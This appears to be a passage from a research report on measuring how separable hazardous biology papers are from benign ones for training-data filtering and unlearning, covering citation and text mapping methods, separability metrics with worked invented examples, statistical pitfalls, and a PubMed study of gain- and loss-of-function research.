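Ordinary modularity can also merge small topics that are barely linked. Merging two groups raises modularity if they share more links than expected by chance, and for small groups in a huge network that expected number is tiny. If the hazardous and virology papers in the example belonged to a network of 1.4 billion links, about 0.002 links would be expected between them, so a single real link would be enough for a merger to raise modularity. Network scientists call this the resolution limit, and Waltman and colleagues chose their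 score partly because it avoids the problem. Researchers can also repeat the clustering at several resolutions and report whether the hazardous papers stay together throughout.

### Which links give the most accurate map

There is no official list of research topics to check a map against, so every test of accuracy needs a substitute. Three large comparisons used different substitutes and ranked the mapping methods differently.

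| Comparison | Papers | Test of a good cluster | Citation links, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyack and Klavans, 2010 | 2.15 million biomedical papers, 2004–2008 | Its papers use similar wording and acknowledge the same grants | Coupling, co-citation, direct citation |
| Klavans and Boyack, 2015 | Up to 48.5 million documents from all fields | It holds many of the works that one long paper cites | Direct citation, coupling, co-citation |
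| Waltman and colleagues, 2019 | About 699,000 papers in cell biology, physics and economics, 2007–2016 | Its papers use similar wording | Coupling, direct citation, co-citation |

Klavans and Boyack, who worked on both earlier studies, attribute the change in their results mainly to the length of time covered. The 2010 study covered five years, too short a period for direct citation to work well, while the 2015 study used 17 years of source papers. The 2015 test also favoured direct citation because it measured how well each map grouped the references of 37,207 papers with at least 100 references each, and those references are themselves direct citations. The researchers acknowledge this circularity but point out that the test papers supplied under 1 per cent of the links on the map. The coupling map was also at a disadvantage because it covered only about 13 per cent as many older documents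 as the direct citation map, and the test counted each missing reference as a separate cluster.

The 2019 comparison by Waltman and colleagues is probably the fairest for mapping a single field over about ten years. They argue that the test should be independent of the method being tested, so they judged citation maps by wording and text maps by citations. Bibliographic coupling beat direct citation in all three fields, and direct citation was especially weak in cell biology, the closest of the three to this report's subject. Combining the three types of citation link did as well as coupling alone or very slightly better. Among the text methods, BM25 did best, and methods that gave common terms full weight did worst.

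Adding text to citations seems to improve maps of the literature. Boyack and Klavans also tested a hybrid that treated words in titles and abstracts as if they were references, and it outperformed bibliographic coupling alone on every measure they used.

In *Semantic maps and metrics for science using deep transformer encoders*, Chambers and Evans (2021) tested embeddings on papers from two neuroscience journals that serve different research communities but share much of their vocabulary. For each of 5,000 sampled papers, they found the 500 papers with the closest embeddings and counted how many came from the same journal. Training the embedding model on the right kind of text mattered more than using the newest type of model, though doing both gave the best results. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the ranking of models is out of date, but the advice to check a model on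 text from the relevant field still seems sound.

All these tests measure how well a map groups papers by subject, not by hazard, and the two aims may conflict. A map that groups well by subject should put a vaccine study next to a dangerous experiment on the same virus. It would be right to show hazardous and beneficial work as entangled, but that would not prove that a classifier trained specifically to recognise hazards must fail.

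### The Map of Science

The largest practical example is the Map of Science, a free online tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

Earlier versions of the Map of Science clustered papers by citations alone. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 126,915 clusters and 1.4 billion citation links. CSET's *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024) reports about 110,000 clusters, still based only on citations. In December 2025, ETO introduced clusters that combine direct citations with the similarity of embedded titles and abstracts. The number of clusters has fallen while the literature has grown, which suggests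 that the number depends more on the method than on how many topics science contains.

Practical choices in the earlier version could hide a small topic. Rahkovsky and colleagues ran the Leiden algorithm at 20 resolutions and kept the one whose average cluster size was closest to their target of several hundred papers, which gave about 224,000 preliminary clusters. They then removed every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, about 43 per cent of the total, because these were noisy and unstable. They moved the papers to whichever remaining cluster they had the most citation links with. A hazardous topic of 30 papers would have lost its own cluster at this step even if the algorithm had separated it perfectly.

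ETO still dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 papers. It also takes several steps to make the clusters stable, which ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset sets out:

1. Combine the citation links and the text links into one network.
2. Set aside papers with too few citation links and all papers less than about 1,000 days old.
3. Run the Leiden algorithm five times with different random starting points.
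4. Discard any citation link whose two papers landed in the same cluster in fewer than three of the five runs.
5. Run the algorithm again on what remains, dissolve the small clusters, and assign every leftover paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to.

The result is very stable, with fewer than 1 per cent of papers changing clusters from one run to the next. However, the fourth step would badly distort a study of entanglement. It removes unstable links, and a link between papers that land in different clusters on every run counts as unstable, so most citations between clusters are lost. A researcher counting links between hazardous and benign clusters has to use the full network, because the cleaned network would show very few whatever the literature was like.

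Papers from roughly the last three years do not affect where the clusters lie. If a new hazardous topic emerged in that time, ETO would spread its papers across older clusters until the next full update.

ETO acknowledges other limits. Some clusters have no clear topic, and an expert might group the papers differently. The map omits unpublished research and papers available only in journals based in China, and its data on the most recent one or two years are incomplete. It is designed for studying areas of research, not for finding individual papers. Licensing prevents ETO from releasing the map's dataset, so outsiders cannot attach their own hazard labels to the papers and count the links. For a study of separability, the Map of Science is therefore more useful as an example of how to build a map than as a source of data.

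### Why a picture is not evidence

The Map of Science displays its clusters as dots on a flat surface, and the distances between dots are only rough guides to how strongly the clusters are connected. ETO explains that a cluster's true position has thousands of dimensions, one for each cluster on the map, and that no two-dimensional picture can represent all the distances correctly. A gap on the map between hazardous research and the rest of virology would therefore be only a rough sign that the two are weakly connected.

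A flat map can distort the relationships among as few as four topics. If each topic is equally related to the other three, all six distances between them should be the same, which is impossible on a flat page. If the topics are placed at the corners of a square, those at opposite corners are 41 per cent farther apart than those along a side, and a reader could easily mistake this for a difference in the research.

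*Science overlay maps* (Rafols, Porter and Leydesdorff, 2009) describes two errors that come from flattening a map of science into two dimensions. A "mirage" places unrelated subjects side by side, as the paper's own map does with palaeontology and the study of paper and wood. A "tunnel" is a strong connection between subjects that look far apart, such as the link between clinical medicine and part of engineering through biomedical engineering and nuclear medicine. A hazardous cluster could therefore look isolated despite a strong connection to vaccine research, or look embedded in virology when the two are unrelated.

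The layout software may also remove links before drawing the map. In the 2010 study by Boyack and Klavans, the layout program typically cut about 60 per cent of the links it received, and was more likely to cut long links between well-connected papers. This produces clearly separated groups, but some of the gaps between them exist because the program deleted the links that crossed them.

Rafols and colleagues find that maps made by very different methods agree on the broad structure of science, such as the position of biomedicine relative to physics, but disagree much more on details. The boundary between hazardous and benign work on the same viruses is such a detail, so agreement on the broad structure gives little reason to trust where a map places it. A visual map can suggest where to look for the boundary, but evidence for it has to come from the links in the original network.

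### Running several methods on the same papers

Different kinds of citation link give different results, so a finding based on only one kind could easily be a product of that choice. Klavans and Boyack reanalysed Small's original data on ten physics papers and found that co-citation correlated at 0.50 with direct citation, while coupling correlated at only 0.16. Boyack and Klavans also describe an earlier comparison by Bo Jarneving, in which a coupling map of 1,691 papers and a co-citation map of 2,094 papers from the same sample shared only 612 papers.

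Agreement between methods is more convincing when their errors have different causes. Waltman and colleagues treat every kind of link as a noisy measurement of how related two papers are. Two citation methods share some errors, because both are affected when an author cites a less relevant paper instead of a better one. Errors in citation and wording links have quite different causes, so if hazardous papers stand apart on both a coupling map and a text map, the separation is probably real.

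Disagreement between the citation and wording maps can also be informative. If hazardous papers have distinctive wording but cite the same sources as benign virology, a text filter might find them fairly easily, but much of the knowledge behind them would remain in the benign papers. If hazardous papers instead form a tight group by citation but read like ordinary virology, a text filter would probably confuse the two. Citation maps also avoid the circularity of selecting hazardous papers by their wording and then mapping them by wording.

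For a fair comparison, each method has to cover the same papers. Suppose a researcher has 200 hazardous papers, 60 of which are too new to have been cited. Co-citation can place only the other 140, while coupling and text can place nearly all 200. If coupling shows more overlap with benign work than co-citation does, the cause might be the method or the 60 extra papers. The researcher can find out by comparing the methods on the 140 papers they can all place, and can report the results for the 60 new ones separately.

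## Calculating how far hazardous texts stand apart

Once researchers have labels and a map, they can calculate how separate the hazardous papers are from the benign ones. They need several scores, because hazardous papers can be concentrated in a few clusters and still have many links to benign work.

An invented corpus makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 papers, of which 1,000 are hazardous, so the base rate is 1 per cent. Cluster A has 1,000 papers, 500 of them hazardous. Cluster B has 4,000 papers, 300 of them hazardous. The other 95,000 papers, 200 of them hazardous, are spread across many other clusters. The links and similarity scores below are also invented.

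| Score | Question it answers | Invented corpus | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in clusters | How much benign work shares clusters with the hazardous papers? | 16% precision at 80% recall | About 1% |
| Cross-link share | How many of the hazardous papers' links lead to benign papers? | 40% | 99% |
| Neighbour share | How many of the papers worded most like a hazardous paper are also hazardous? | 45% | 1% |
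| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How different are the topics of hazardous and benign papers? | 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Classifier precision at fixed recall | How many of a trained classifier's flags are correct when it catches a given share of the hazardous papers? | 32% precision at 95% recall | 1% |

### Concentration in clusters

Concentration shows how much benign work a developer would lose by removing whole clusters. A researcher adds clusters to a list until they hold a chosen share of the hazardous papers, and then calculates the precision:

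precision = hazardous papers in the listed clusters ÷ all papers in the listed clusters

Removing cluster A gives 50 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision, with the loss of 500 of the 99,000 benign papers, or 0.5 per cent. Removing A and B raises recall to 80 per cent, but precision falls to 16 per cent and the loss of benign papers rises to 4.2 per cent. The number of benign papers lost for each hazardous paper removed rises from one in cluster A to about 12 in cluster B and 474 in the rest of the archive. Whether this corpus counts as separable therefore depends on how many of the hazardous papers a developer needs to remove.

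Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, calculated the same score for 10,191 subject headings in a collection of 2.9 million biomedical papers. For each subject, they listed clusters in order, starting with the one that had the most papers on it, until they had covered 25, 50 or 75 per cent of those papers. *Clustering More than Two Million Biomedical Publications* instead ranks clusters by the share of their papers that carry the label. Both orders put A before B, but a cluster of 20 papers, all hazardous, would come first by share and well down the list by count. Ranking by share suits a developer who wants to lose as little benign work as possible.

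A fixed threshold is cruder. ETO tags a cluster with an emerging technology, such as computer vision, if at least 10 per cent of the cluster's recent papers concern that technology. The same rule for hazards would tag cluster A but not cluster B, where the hazardous share is 7.5 per cent, missing 300 hazardous papers.

Very small clusters can make any set of papers look concentrated. Suppose an algorithm divides the archive into 20,000 clusters of five papers, and the 1,000 hazardous labels are assigned at random. Nearly every cluster with a hazardous paper then has exactly one, so selecting enough of these clusters to reach 50 per cent recall gives a precision of about 21 per cent. That is 21 times the base rate of 1 per cent, even though the labels are random. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the labels many times, repeating the selection each time, and comparing the real score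 with the scores from shuffled labels.

A related measure, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squares of each cluster's share of the hazardous papers. In the invented corpus it is 0.5² + 0.3² plus a negligible amount for the thinly spread remainder, or about 0.34. It would be 1 if all the hazardous papers were in one cluster. However, the index doesn't account for benign papers, so an algorithm could score 1 by putting the entire archive into a single cluster.

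How concentrated hazardous biology looks probably also depends on the kind of definition used. Bascur and colleagues compared 14 categories of subject under 45 combinations of settings. On citation maps, diseases were the most concentrated category in all 45, organisms usually came second, and scientific disciplines were near the bottom. This fits an earlier finding, which they cite, that research on invasive species is scattered on maps across clusters about particular organisms. Papers selected using a list of pathogens would therefore probably be more concentrated than papers selected by type of experiment, even if selecting by experiment came closer to capturing what would help an attacker.

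### Links between hazardous and benign papers

The cross-link share measures entanglement directly:

cross-link share = links from hazardous to benign papers ÷ all link ends at hazardous papers

Every link has two ends. Suppose each paper in the invented corpus has 20 links, so the 1,000 hazardous papers have 20,000 link ends. Of these, 8,000 belong to links with benign papers, and the other 12,000 belong to 6,000 links between two hazardous papers. The cross-link share is 8,000 ÷ 20,000, or 40 per cent.

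*Community Structure in Large Networks* (2008) uses this definition for a set that contains no more than half of the network, and calls it conductance. Counting each link between hazardous papers only once would give 8,000 ÷ 14,000, or 57 per cent, from the same data, so a study has to state which count it used.

If papers were linked regardless of hazard, 99 per cent of links would lead to benign papers, because 99 per cent of the papers are benign. But papers differ in how many links they have, so researchers get a better baseline by rewiring the network at random while keeping each paper's number of links the same. For instance, if hazardous papers had 40 links each and benign papers 20, about 98 per cent of the rewired links would lead to benign papers.

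The hazardous papers in this corpus are clearly clustered, but also clearly entangled with benign work. Of their links, 60 per cent go to other hazardous papers, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance, yet the average hazardous paper still has eight links to benign papers. Someone could therefore accurately cite the 60-fold excess over chance to support the narrow view of hazardous biology, or the 40 per cent of links that lead to benign papers to support the broad view.

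The entanglement is also lopsided. Benign papers have 1.98 million link ends, and only 0.4 per cent of those ends belong to links with hazardous papers. Removing the hazardous papers would barely affect most benign research, but it would leave much of the work that the hazardous papers draw on in the archive.

Random rewiring is an easy baseline to beat, because papers on almost any topic link to one another more than chance would predict. *Community Structure in Large Networks* examined more than 100 networks, including citations between physics papers and between US patents. The best-isolated groups typically had about 100 members, and larger groups blended more and more into the rest of the network. A set of 1,000 hazardous papers should therefore be compared with benign topics of similar size. If those topics typically have a cross-link share of 45 per cent, then hazardous biology at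 40 per cent is about as separate as a typical topic of its size.

The hazardous papers can have a low cross-link share without forming one coherent topic. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) notes that this score, called conductance, depends little on how densely a group is linked inside. In its example, two groups are each fully linked internally, but one has almost three times the conductance of the other because it has more outside links. *Community Structure in Large Networks* found that joining unrelated groups often lowered conductance. This matters to anyone who wants to describe hazardous biology as a field, but it hardly matters for filtering, since a developer can remove ten isolated groups as easily as one.

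The score also falls to zero if a researcher labels every paper hazardous, because no benign papers are left to link to. A lower score under a broader definition therefore doesn't necessarily mean better separation.

### Neighbours and distances in embedding space

For a map based on wording, researchers can find the papers whose embeddings lie closest to each hazardous paper and count how many of them are hazardous:

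neighbour share = average, over all hazardous papers, of (hazardous papers among the k nearest ÷ k)

The researcher chooses k, the number of neighbours. Suppose k is 10 and the neighbour share in the invented corpus is 45 per cent. Chance would give 1 per cent, so the hazardous papers have fairly distinctive wording. An average of 45 per cent could mean that each hazardous paper has four or five hazardous neighbours, in which case a filter based on wording would have difficulty with all of them. It could also mean that 450 papers have only hazardous neighbours and the other 550 have none, in which case a filter could remove the first group cleanly but would probably miss the second. A study should therefore report the distribution as well as the average.

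The choice of k can change the score considerably. Chambers and Evans tested two neuroscience journals and found that 83 to 91 per cent of a paper's 500 nearest neighbours came from its own journal, depending on the embedding model. When they widened the neighbourhood to as many papers as the journal had in the collection, the range fell to 62 to 69 per cent. Chance alone would give about half if the two journals were of equal size, so the same figures would be stronger evidence of separation for a label with a base rate of 1 per cent. A large k also limits the maximum score. With 1,000 hazardous papers and k set to 2,000, at most 50 per cent of a paper's neighbours can be hazardous.

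Other scores compare whole groups of embeddings. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, propose an entanglement score for a forget set and a retain set:

entanglement score = (spread of the forget set + spread of the retain set) ÷ average squared distance of the two sets' centres from the overall centre

The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its members from their own centre. The entanglement score rises as the two sets become more spread out and their centres get closer together. Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image-recognition models, choosing forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. Every unlearning method they tried did worse when entanglement was high.

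A score based on centres can be badly wrong when the hazardous texts form several groups. If two tight groups of hazardous papers lay on opposite sides of the benign papers, their common centre would fall among the benign papers. The entanglement score would then be very high, even though a filter could easily remove both groups. The mistake could be detected from the neighbour share, which would be close to 100 per cent.

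Some evidence suggests that such scores track how much other knowledge a model loses when it is made to forget biology. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles but varied how strongly the training confined biology to its own part of the model. They averaged each model's internal states over each passage to get one embedding per text, then compared biology with other subjects using three scores. The models ranged from more to less entangled on all three. When the researchers made each model forget the same amount of biology, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under two unlearning methods. Under a third method they lost about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error.

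The texts were the same for all six models, so the differences in entanglement came from the training. A score calculated from embeddings therefore depends partly on the model that produced them, and a developer cannot assume that the same texts will be equally easy to separate in another model's embeddings. Wybitul and colleagues also caution that the absolute values of their scores are not comparable between pairs of subjects, so they report only changes relative to an ordinary model. Researchers should be equally careful about ranking subjects such as virology and chemistry by their entanglement scores.

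### Divergence between topic mixtures

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how differently two sets of papers are spread across topics. Let P be the share of hazardous papers in each topic, Q the share of benign papers, and M the average of the two:

divergence = ½ × sum of [P × log₂(P ÷ M)] + ½ × sum of [Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)]

The result is 0 if the two mixtures are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common. If cluster A, cluster B and the rest of the archive count as three topics, the calculation begins with these shares:

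| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Rest of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers (P) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Benign papers (Q) | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.958 |
| Average (M) | 0.253 | 0.169 | 0.579 |

The first sum comes to 0.44 and the second to 0.59, so the divergence is 0.51. This means that if someone picks a hazardous or a benign paper with equal probability and reveals only its topic, knowing the topic removes, on average, about half of the uncertainty about which kind of paper it is.

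Divergence is useful for comparing subjects, but it is a poor guide to how many benign papers a filter would remove for each hazardous one, because it gives both sets equal weight however rare the hazardous papers are. If the archive gained another 99,000 benign papers with the same mixture of topics, the divergence would still be 0.51, but the precision of removing A and B would fall from 16 to 9 per cent.

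The divergence can also barely change when separation improves a lot. Suppose a finer map split cluster A into 500 hazardous papers and 500 benign ones. A developer could then remove the hazardous half with 100 per cent precision instead of 50 per cent, but the divergence would rise only from 0.51 to 0.53, because those 500 benign papers are a very small share of all benign papers.

Researchers can apply the same formula to words instead of topics. *Clustering More than Two Million Biomedical Publications* used it to compare the words in each paper with those in its whole cluster. Larger clusters have more varied wording, so the study also calculated the divergence for random clusters of each size, including 5,000 random clusters of 20 papers. A study of hazardous biology needs a similar baseline because, with thousands of possible words, even a random set of papers will differ somewhat from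 the rest of the archive, and small sets will differ more.

### A classifier's precision at fixed recall

A trained classifier comes closest to the filter that a developer would use. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of the hazardous papers in the invented corpus and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the benign ones. It correctly flags 950 papers and wrongly flags 1,980, so its precision is 950 ÷ 2,930, or 32 per cent. Even so, it does much better than removing clusters A and B, which catches fewer hazardous papers and removes more than twice as many benign ones. The classifier does better because it can tell papers apart within a cluster.

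Two thirds of the flags are wrong, although the classifier rarely makes a mistake about any particular paper. The reason is the base rate. There are 99 benign papers for every hazardous one, so a small share of the benign papers outnumbers a large share of the hazardous ones. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the relationship, which can be written with b as the base rate:

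precision = (recall × b) ÷ [recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)]

Recall and the false-positive rate describe what the classifier does to hazardous and benign papers separately, so neither depends on how common each kind is. Precision does, as the same classifier shows at four base rates:

| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
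| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Reaching 90 per cent precision at the 1 per cent base rate would require cutting the false flags from 1,980 to about 105, which is roughly one for every thousand benign papers. Perfect recall would not help much. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that catches every positive case and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the negatives. If there is one positive for every 100 negatives, half of its flags are false.

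A study can easily hide this problem by testing on equal numbers of hazardous and benign papers, where the first classifier's precision would be 98 per cent. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, warn that unrealistic test sets are a common source of overoptimistic results. Such test sets can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a second, more cautious classifier catches 70 per cent of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the benign ones. On a balanced test set, the first classifier has the higher F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, at 0.96 against 0.82. In the archive, the second scores higher, at 0.78 against 0.48.

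Researchers often display a classifier's performance on an ROC plot, which shows recall against the false-positive rate. The first classifier would sit near the corner of this plot that represents perfect performance. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that ROC plots can easily mislead readers when positive cases are rare, and recommends plotting precision against recall. For the same reason, a comparison of two filters should measure both filters' precision at the same recall and at the expected base rate.

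### Errors that distort the scores

Any of these scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to hazard. The most serious error is probably circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to select groups and then to test for a difference between them. This can produce an apparent effect from pure noise. Labelling papers by keyword and then measuring their separation by wording has the same flaw.

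Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, trained classifiers on keyword labels for six collections of news stories, forum posts and film reviews. Between 11 and 32 per cent of the labels were wrong, depending on the collection. The classifiers learned to be highly confident whenever a keyword appeared, even when the label was wrong. When the researchers scattered the same number of errors at random, confidence was still a good guide to the correct label, so the main problem was that the errors followed the keywords.

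One sign of circularity is that a set of papers looks very separate by wording but not by citations. The simplest check is to delete the keywords from the texts and measure again, a remedy that Dong and colleagues found effective. If the neighbour share in the invented corpus fell from 45 to 10 per cent after the deletion, most of the apparent separation would depend on the keywords. Some of that separation might still be real, since a pathogen's name also indicates the subject, so the fall is an upper limit on what circularity could explain. A stronger check is to have experts label a sample without using the keyword list.

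Choosing clusters can be circular too. If a researcher picks the clusters with the largest number of hazardous papers, some may rank highly by chance, which can inflate precision and recall calculated on the same papers. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* recommends using separate data for selection and testing. A researcher could choose the clusters using half of the labelled papers and calculate precision and recall on the other half.

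Another error arises when the forget and retain texts differ in style or source. If the hazardous texts are research papers and the benign ones are encyclopaedia articles, a classifier can score almost perfectly by recognising the format. Chambers and Evans left out papers without an abstract because text length alone might have made them easy to distinguish. A classifier that works well with only the length, date and source of each text is a warning sign. Researchers can prevent the problem by matching hazardous and benign texts on those features. They can also check whether the classifier learns source rather than hazard by training it to separate two benign sets that differ in source in the same way.

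A retain set can also be too far in subject from the hazardous texts. Wybitul and colleagues separated medicine, chemistry and earth science from history and culture, and found that unlearning biology did more damage to the first group, which is closer to biology. Repeating each score with only neighbouring virology and immunology as the benign comparison checks for this problem in hazardous biology. In the invented corpus, cluster B alone has a base rate of 7.5 per cent, so chance levels must also be recalculated for the smaller collection.

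Gaps in the data can raise or lower the scores. If an archive contains only abstracts, papers that share a method may look unrelated. Researchers can check this by comparing abstract and full-text scores for the papers they have in full. An embedding model may also group papers by language before subject. If most of the hazardous papers' neighbours share their language, researchers should calculate the scores separately for each language.

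Missing journals distort citation scores when a larger share of some kinds of links is lost than of others. If a database omitted a quarter of the 8,000 links between hazardous and benign papers but none of the links among hazardous papers, the cross-link share would fall from 40 to 33 per cent, making the hazardous papers look more separate than they are. A large number of references that match no paper in the database is a sign of this problem. A researcher can test how much the score changes when those references count as links to benign work.

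Researchers can calculate how much unpublished papers might change recall, even though no check can recover them. Suppose the archive lacks 100 hazardous papers. If all 100 belonged in cluster A, removing A and B would have a recall of 82 per cent. If all 100 belonged outside both clusters, recall would be 73 per cent. Reporting this range is better than assuming that the missing papers resemble the published ones.

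Review articles can distort co-citation measures because they cite so many papers. ETO treats any article with between 100 and 1,000 references as a review. A review with 200 references creates 19,900 co-citation pairs, and an ordinary paper with 30 references creates 435, so one review counts as much as about 46 ordinary papers. A few broad reviews could therefore make hazardous and benign work look thoroughly mixed. If so, the cross-link share will fall sharply when the researcher leaves out a few papers with very long reference lists. One remedy is to give every citing paper the same total weight, divided among its pairs.

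Some reviews repeat hazardous findings, so researchers should not exclude reviews altogether. They should calculate the links with and without reviews, and label reviews for hazard like any other text.

The hardest error to detect is missing a hazard that arises only from combining benign papers. Because no single paper is hazardous, none gets labeled, and all five scores omit this hazard. If a model still has a dangerous ability after a developer has removed every flagged text from its training data, this error may be the cause, but the filter might also have missed papers that are hazardous on their own. Vetted experts could check more directly by listing, under restricted access, the components that a dangerous ability requires and counting the benign papers that contain each one.

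Such a hazard can sometimes be separated from beneficial research. Suppose an ability needs three components, which appear in 5,000, 900 and 60 benign papers. If all three are indispensable, the developer could block the ability by removing the third, losing only 60 benign papers. If the third has substitutes, the developer would have to remove those as well, and the loss could rise to thousands of papers. The minimum loss therefore depends on the least common indispensable component, and identifying it requires expert judgement that no map of the literature can provide.

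### What a study should report

A study should report its scores under several definitions of hazard, because changing the definition can move precision and recall in opposite directions. Suppose cluster A contains 1,000 papers. If a strict definition covers 100 papers, 90 of them in cluster A, removing the cluster would have 90 per cent recall but only 9 per cent precision. If a broad definition covers 5,000 papers, 800 of them in cluster A, removing it would have 16 per cent recall and 80 per cent precision.

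A study should also vary the linking method and the resolution. Bascur and colleagues found that for every category of subject, citation maps did better under some settings and text maps under others. With three definitions, three kinds of link and three resolutions, a study would have 27 values for each map-based score. It should publish all of them, because a researcher who picks one can usually find a value to support either the view that hazardous biology is separable or the view that it isn't. The study should also name its main setting before calculating any results.

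Next to each score, a study should give its random baseline and the scores of benign topics of similar size.

Uncertainty ranges matter most for precision, which is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 10 of 500 benign test papers, its measured false-positive rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 3.6 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent, precision could then be from about 20 to 50 per cent. Brabec and colleagues prove that the range for precision is never wider than the larger of the relative errors in recall and the false-positive rate. Knowing both rates to within a tenth of their value therefore narrows precision to a range of at most 10 percentage points. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2 per cent that closely takes about 19,000 benign test papers.

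Brabec and colleagues also advise against discarding test papers to match the real base rate. A researcher with 200 hazardous and 2,000 benign test papers would have to throw away 180 hazardous ones to reach about 1 per cent, and the remaining 20 would give only a very rough estimate of recall. It is better to keep every paper, estimate the two rates separately and put the real base rate into the formula.

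Uncertainty comes from clustering and labelling as well as sampling. Clusters change somewhat when the algorithm starts from a different random point, and labels change with the person or model that assigns them. Researchers can repeat the calculation for each clustering run and each set of labels. If one judge's labels give a precision of 16 per cent and another's give 40 per cent, the study should report a range at least that wide, even if the sampling error for each judge is small.

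## What studies of the published literature have found

No published study appears to have directly measured how separable hazardous biology is from benign biology, either by co-citation or by overlap of topics. Unpublished measurements may exist, because anyone who holds the necessary list of hazardous papers has good reason to keep it private. Researchers have published work on related questions, such as how often experiments make pathogens more or less dangerous, how fast pandemic research has grown and who collaborates on dangerous agents. The bioRxiv screening by Sharma and colleagues is also related work, since it estimated a base rate without mapping any links. CSET's 2023 study of pathogen research is the most informative of these studies.

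### Gain and loss of function in PubMed

Schuerger and colleagues searched PubMed, a US government database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts, for papers from 2000 to mid-2022 that report gain or loss of function in a pathogen. Gain of function means the pathogen becomes better at causing disease, for instance because it spreads more easily or resists a drug, and loss of function means it becomes worse.

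PubMed tags its papers with standard subject headings, but Schuerger and colleagues found no reliable way to identify this research by heading. They used the headings only to narrow the database to 159,227 candidates, all research articles about pathogens or infections that also had an animal heading. This step excluded reviews and papers without an abstract.

The team read more than 300 papers to settle its criteria, then turned those criteria into 201 simple rules. Under one rule, mention of a human trial counted as evidence against gain of function. The combined rules gave each paper a rough label, and the researchers trained a neural network on those labels, so the classifier learned from expert-written rules rather than from papers that experts had labelled one at a time. Experts later read 488 of the roughly 7,000 papers that the classifier found.

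| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Reports both gain and loss of function | 29% |
| Develops or tests a vaccine | 24% |
| Develops or tests a vaccine, among loss-only papers | 35% |
| Develops or tests a vaccine, among papers with both | 15% |
| Develops or tests a vaccine, among gain-only papers | 13% |
| Involves more than one institution | 67% |

Most of the work concerned widespread diseases. The most frequently studied viruses belonged to families that infect large numbers of people or livestock, such as the influenza, herpes and dengue families. Nearly a third of the papers studied bacteria.

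The total of 7,000 is less certain than the shares. Experts checked the classifier on two further samples and estimated its recall at 80 per cent and its precision at 58 per cent. Schuerger and colleagues do not make clear whether the 7,000 papers include the wrong flags. If they do, the true number of gain- and loss-of-function papers is about 5,100:

7,000 × 0.58 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 5,100

If the researchers had already removed the false positives, the true number is 7,000 ÷ 0.80, or 8,750. Either figure leaves out papers that never became candidates, research in other languages, and work that companies did not publish.

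The labels look sound. When the experts independently labelled the same 50 papers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, higher than GPT-4.1 scored on any criterion in the bioRxiv study. But the experts were judging whether an experiment had changed what a pathogen can do, which is much easier than judging whether a paper would help someone cause a pandemic.

### How far gain and loss overlap

For the vaccine shares of the three groups to average 24 per cent, about 47 per cent of all the papers must report only a loss of function and about 24 per cent only a gain. Thus 53 per cent of the papers report some gain of function, and more than half of those also report a loss. A developer who removed every paper that reports a gain would also remove 38 per cent of the papers that report a loss.

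The overlap with vaccine research is smaller than the headline figure of 24 per cent suggests. About 14 per cent of the papers with any gain of function involve developing or testing a vaccine, and more than two thirds of the vaccine papers involve only loss of function. These estimates rest on small numbers. The sample had roughly 117 papers with only gain of function, about 15 of them on vaccines, so the true share for that group could plausibly be from 8 to 20 per cent. The definition of vaccine research also excluded basic research that later helps someone else design a vaccine, so the real contribution of gain-of-function papers is probably larger.

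The two kinds of research share their methods, but Schuerger and colleagues found differences in how often each kind uses them. One common technique appears in 42 per cent of gain-only papers, 22 per cent of papers with both and 10 per cent of loss-only papers. If a filter flagged every paper using this technique, 78 per cent of the flagged papers would report gain of function, compared with 53 per cent of papers flagged at random. The filter would catch only 31 per cent of the gain-of-function papers. A paper's methods therefore provide some information about which kind of result it reports, but far too little to sort papers by.

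### Why this is not a measure of hazard

Schuerger and colleagues conclude that gain- and loss-of-function research are "intertwined", and that rules restricting one would also restrict the other. Gain and loss of function do not correspond to hazard and benefit, however, so this does not prove that hazardous and beneficial biology are entangled. For example, adapting a virus to infect mice to test a drug on them is a gain-of-function experiment that may endanger nobody, and a loss-of-function paper can reveal which features make a pathogen dangerous.

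The study also covers all pathogens, most of which are not high-risk. The researchers matched each of the 488 papers to the biosafety level that US health authorities recommend for its pathogen, on a scale from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for the most dangerous. About 69 per cent of the papers involved pathogens below level 3, 25 per cent involved pathogens at level 3, under 1 per cent involved pathogens at level 4, and the rest involved pathogens with no assigned level. These levels describe how to handle a pathogen safely in a laboratory, which is only loosely related to whether it could cause a pandemic.

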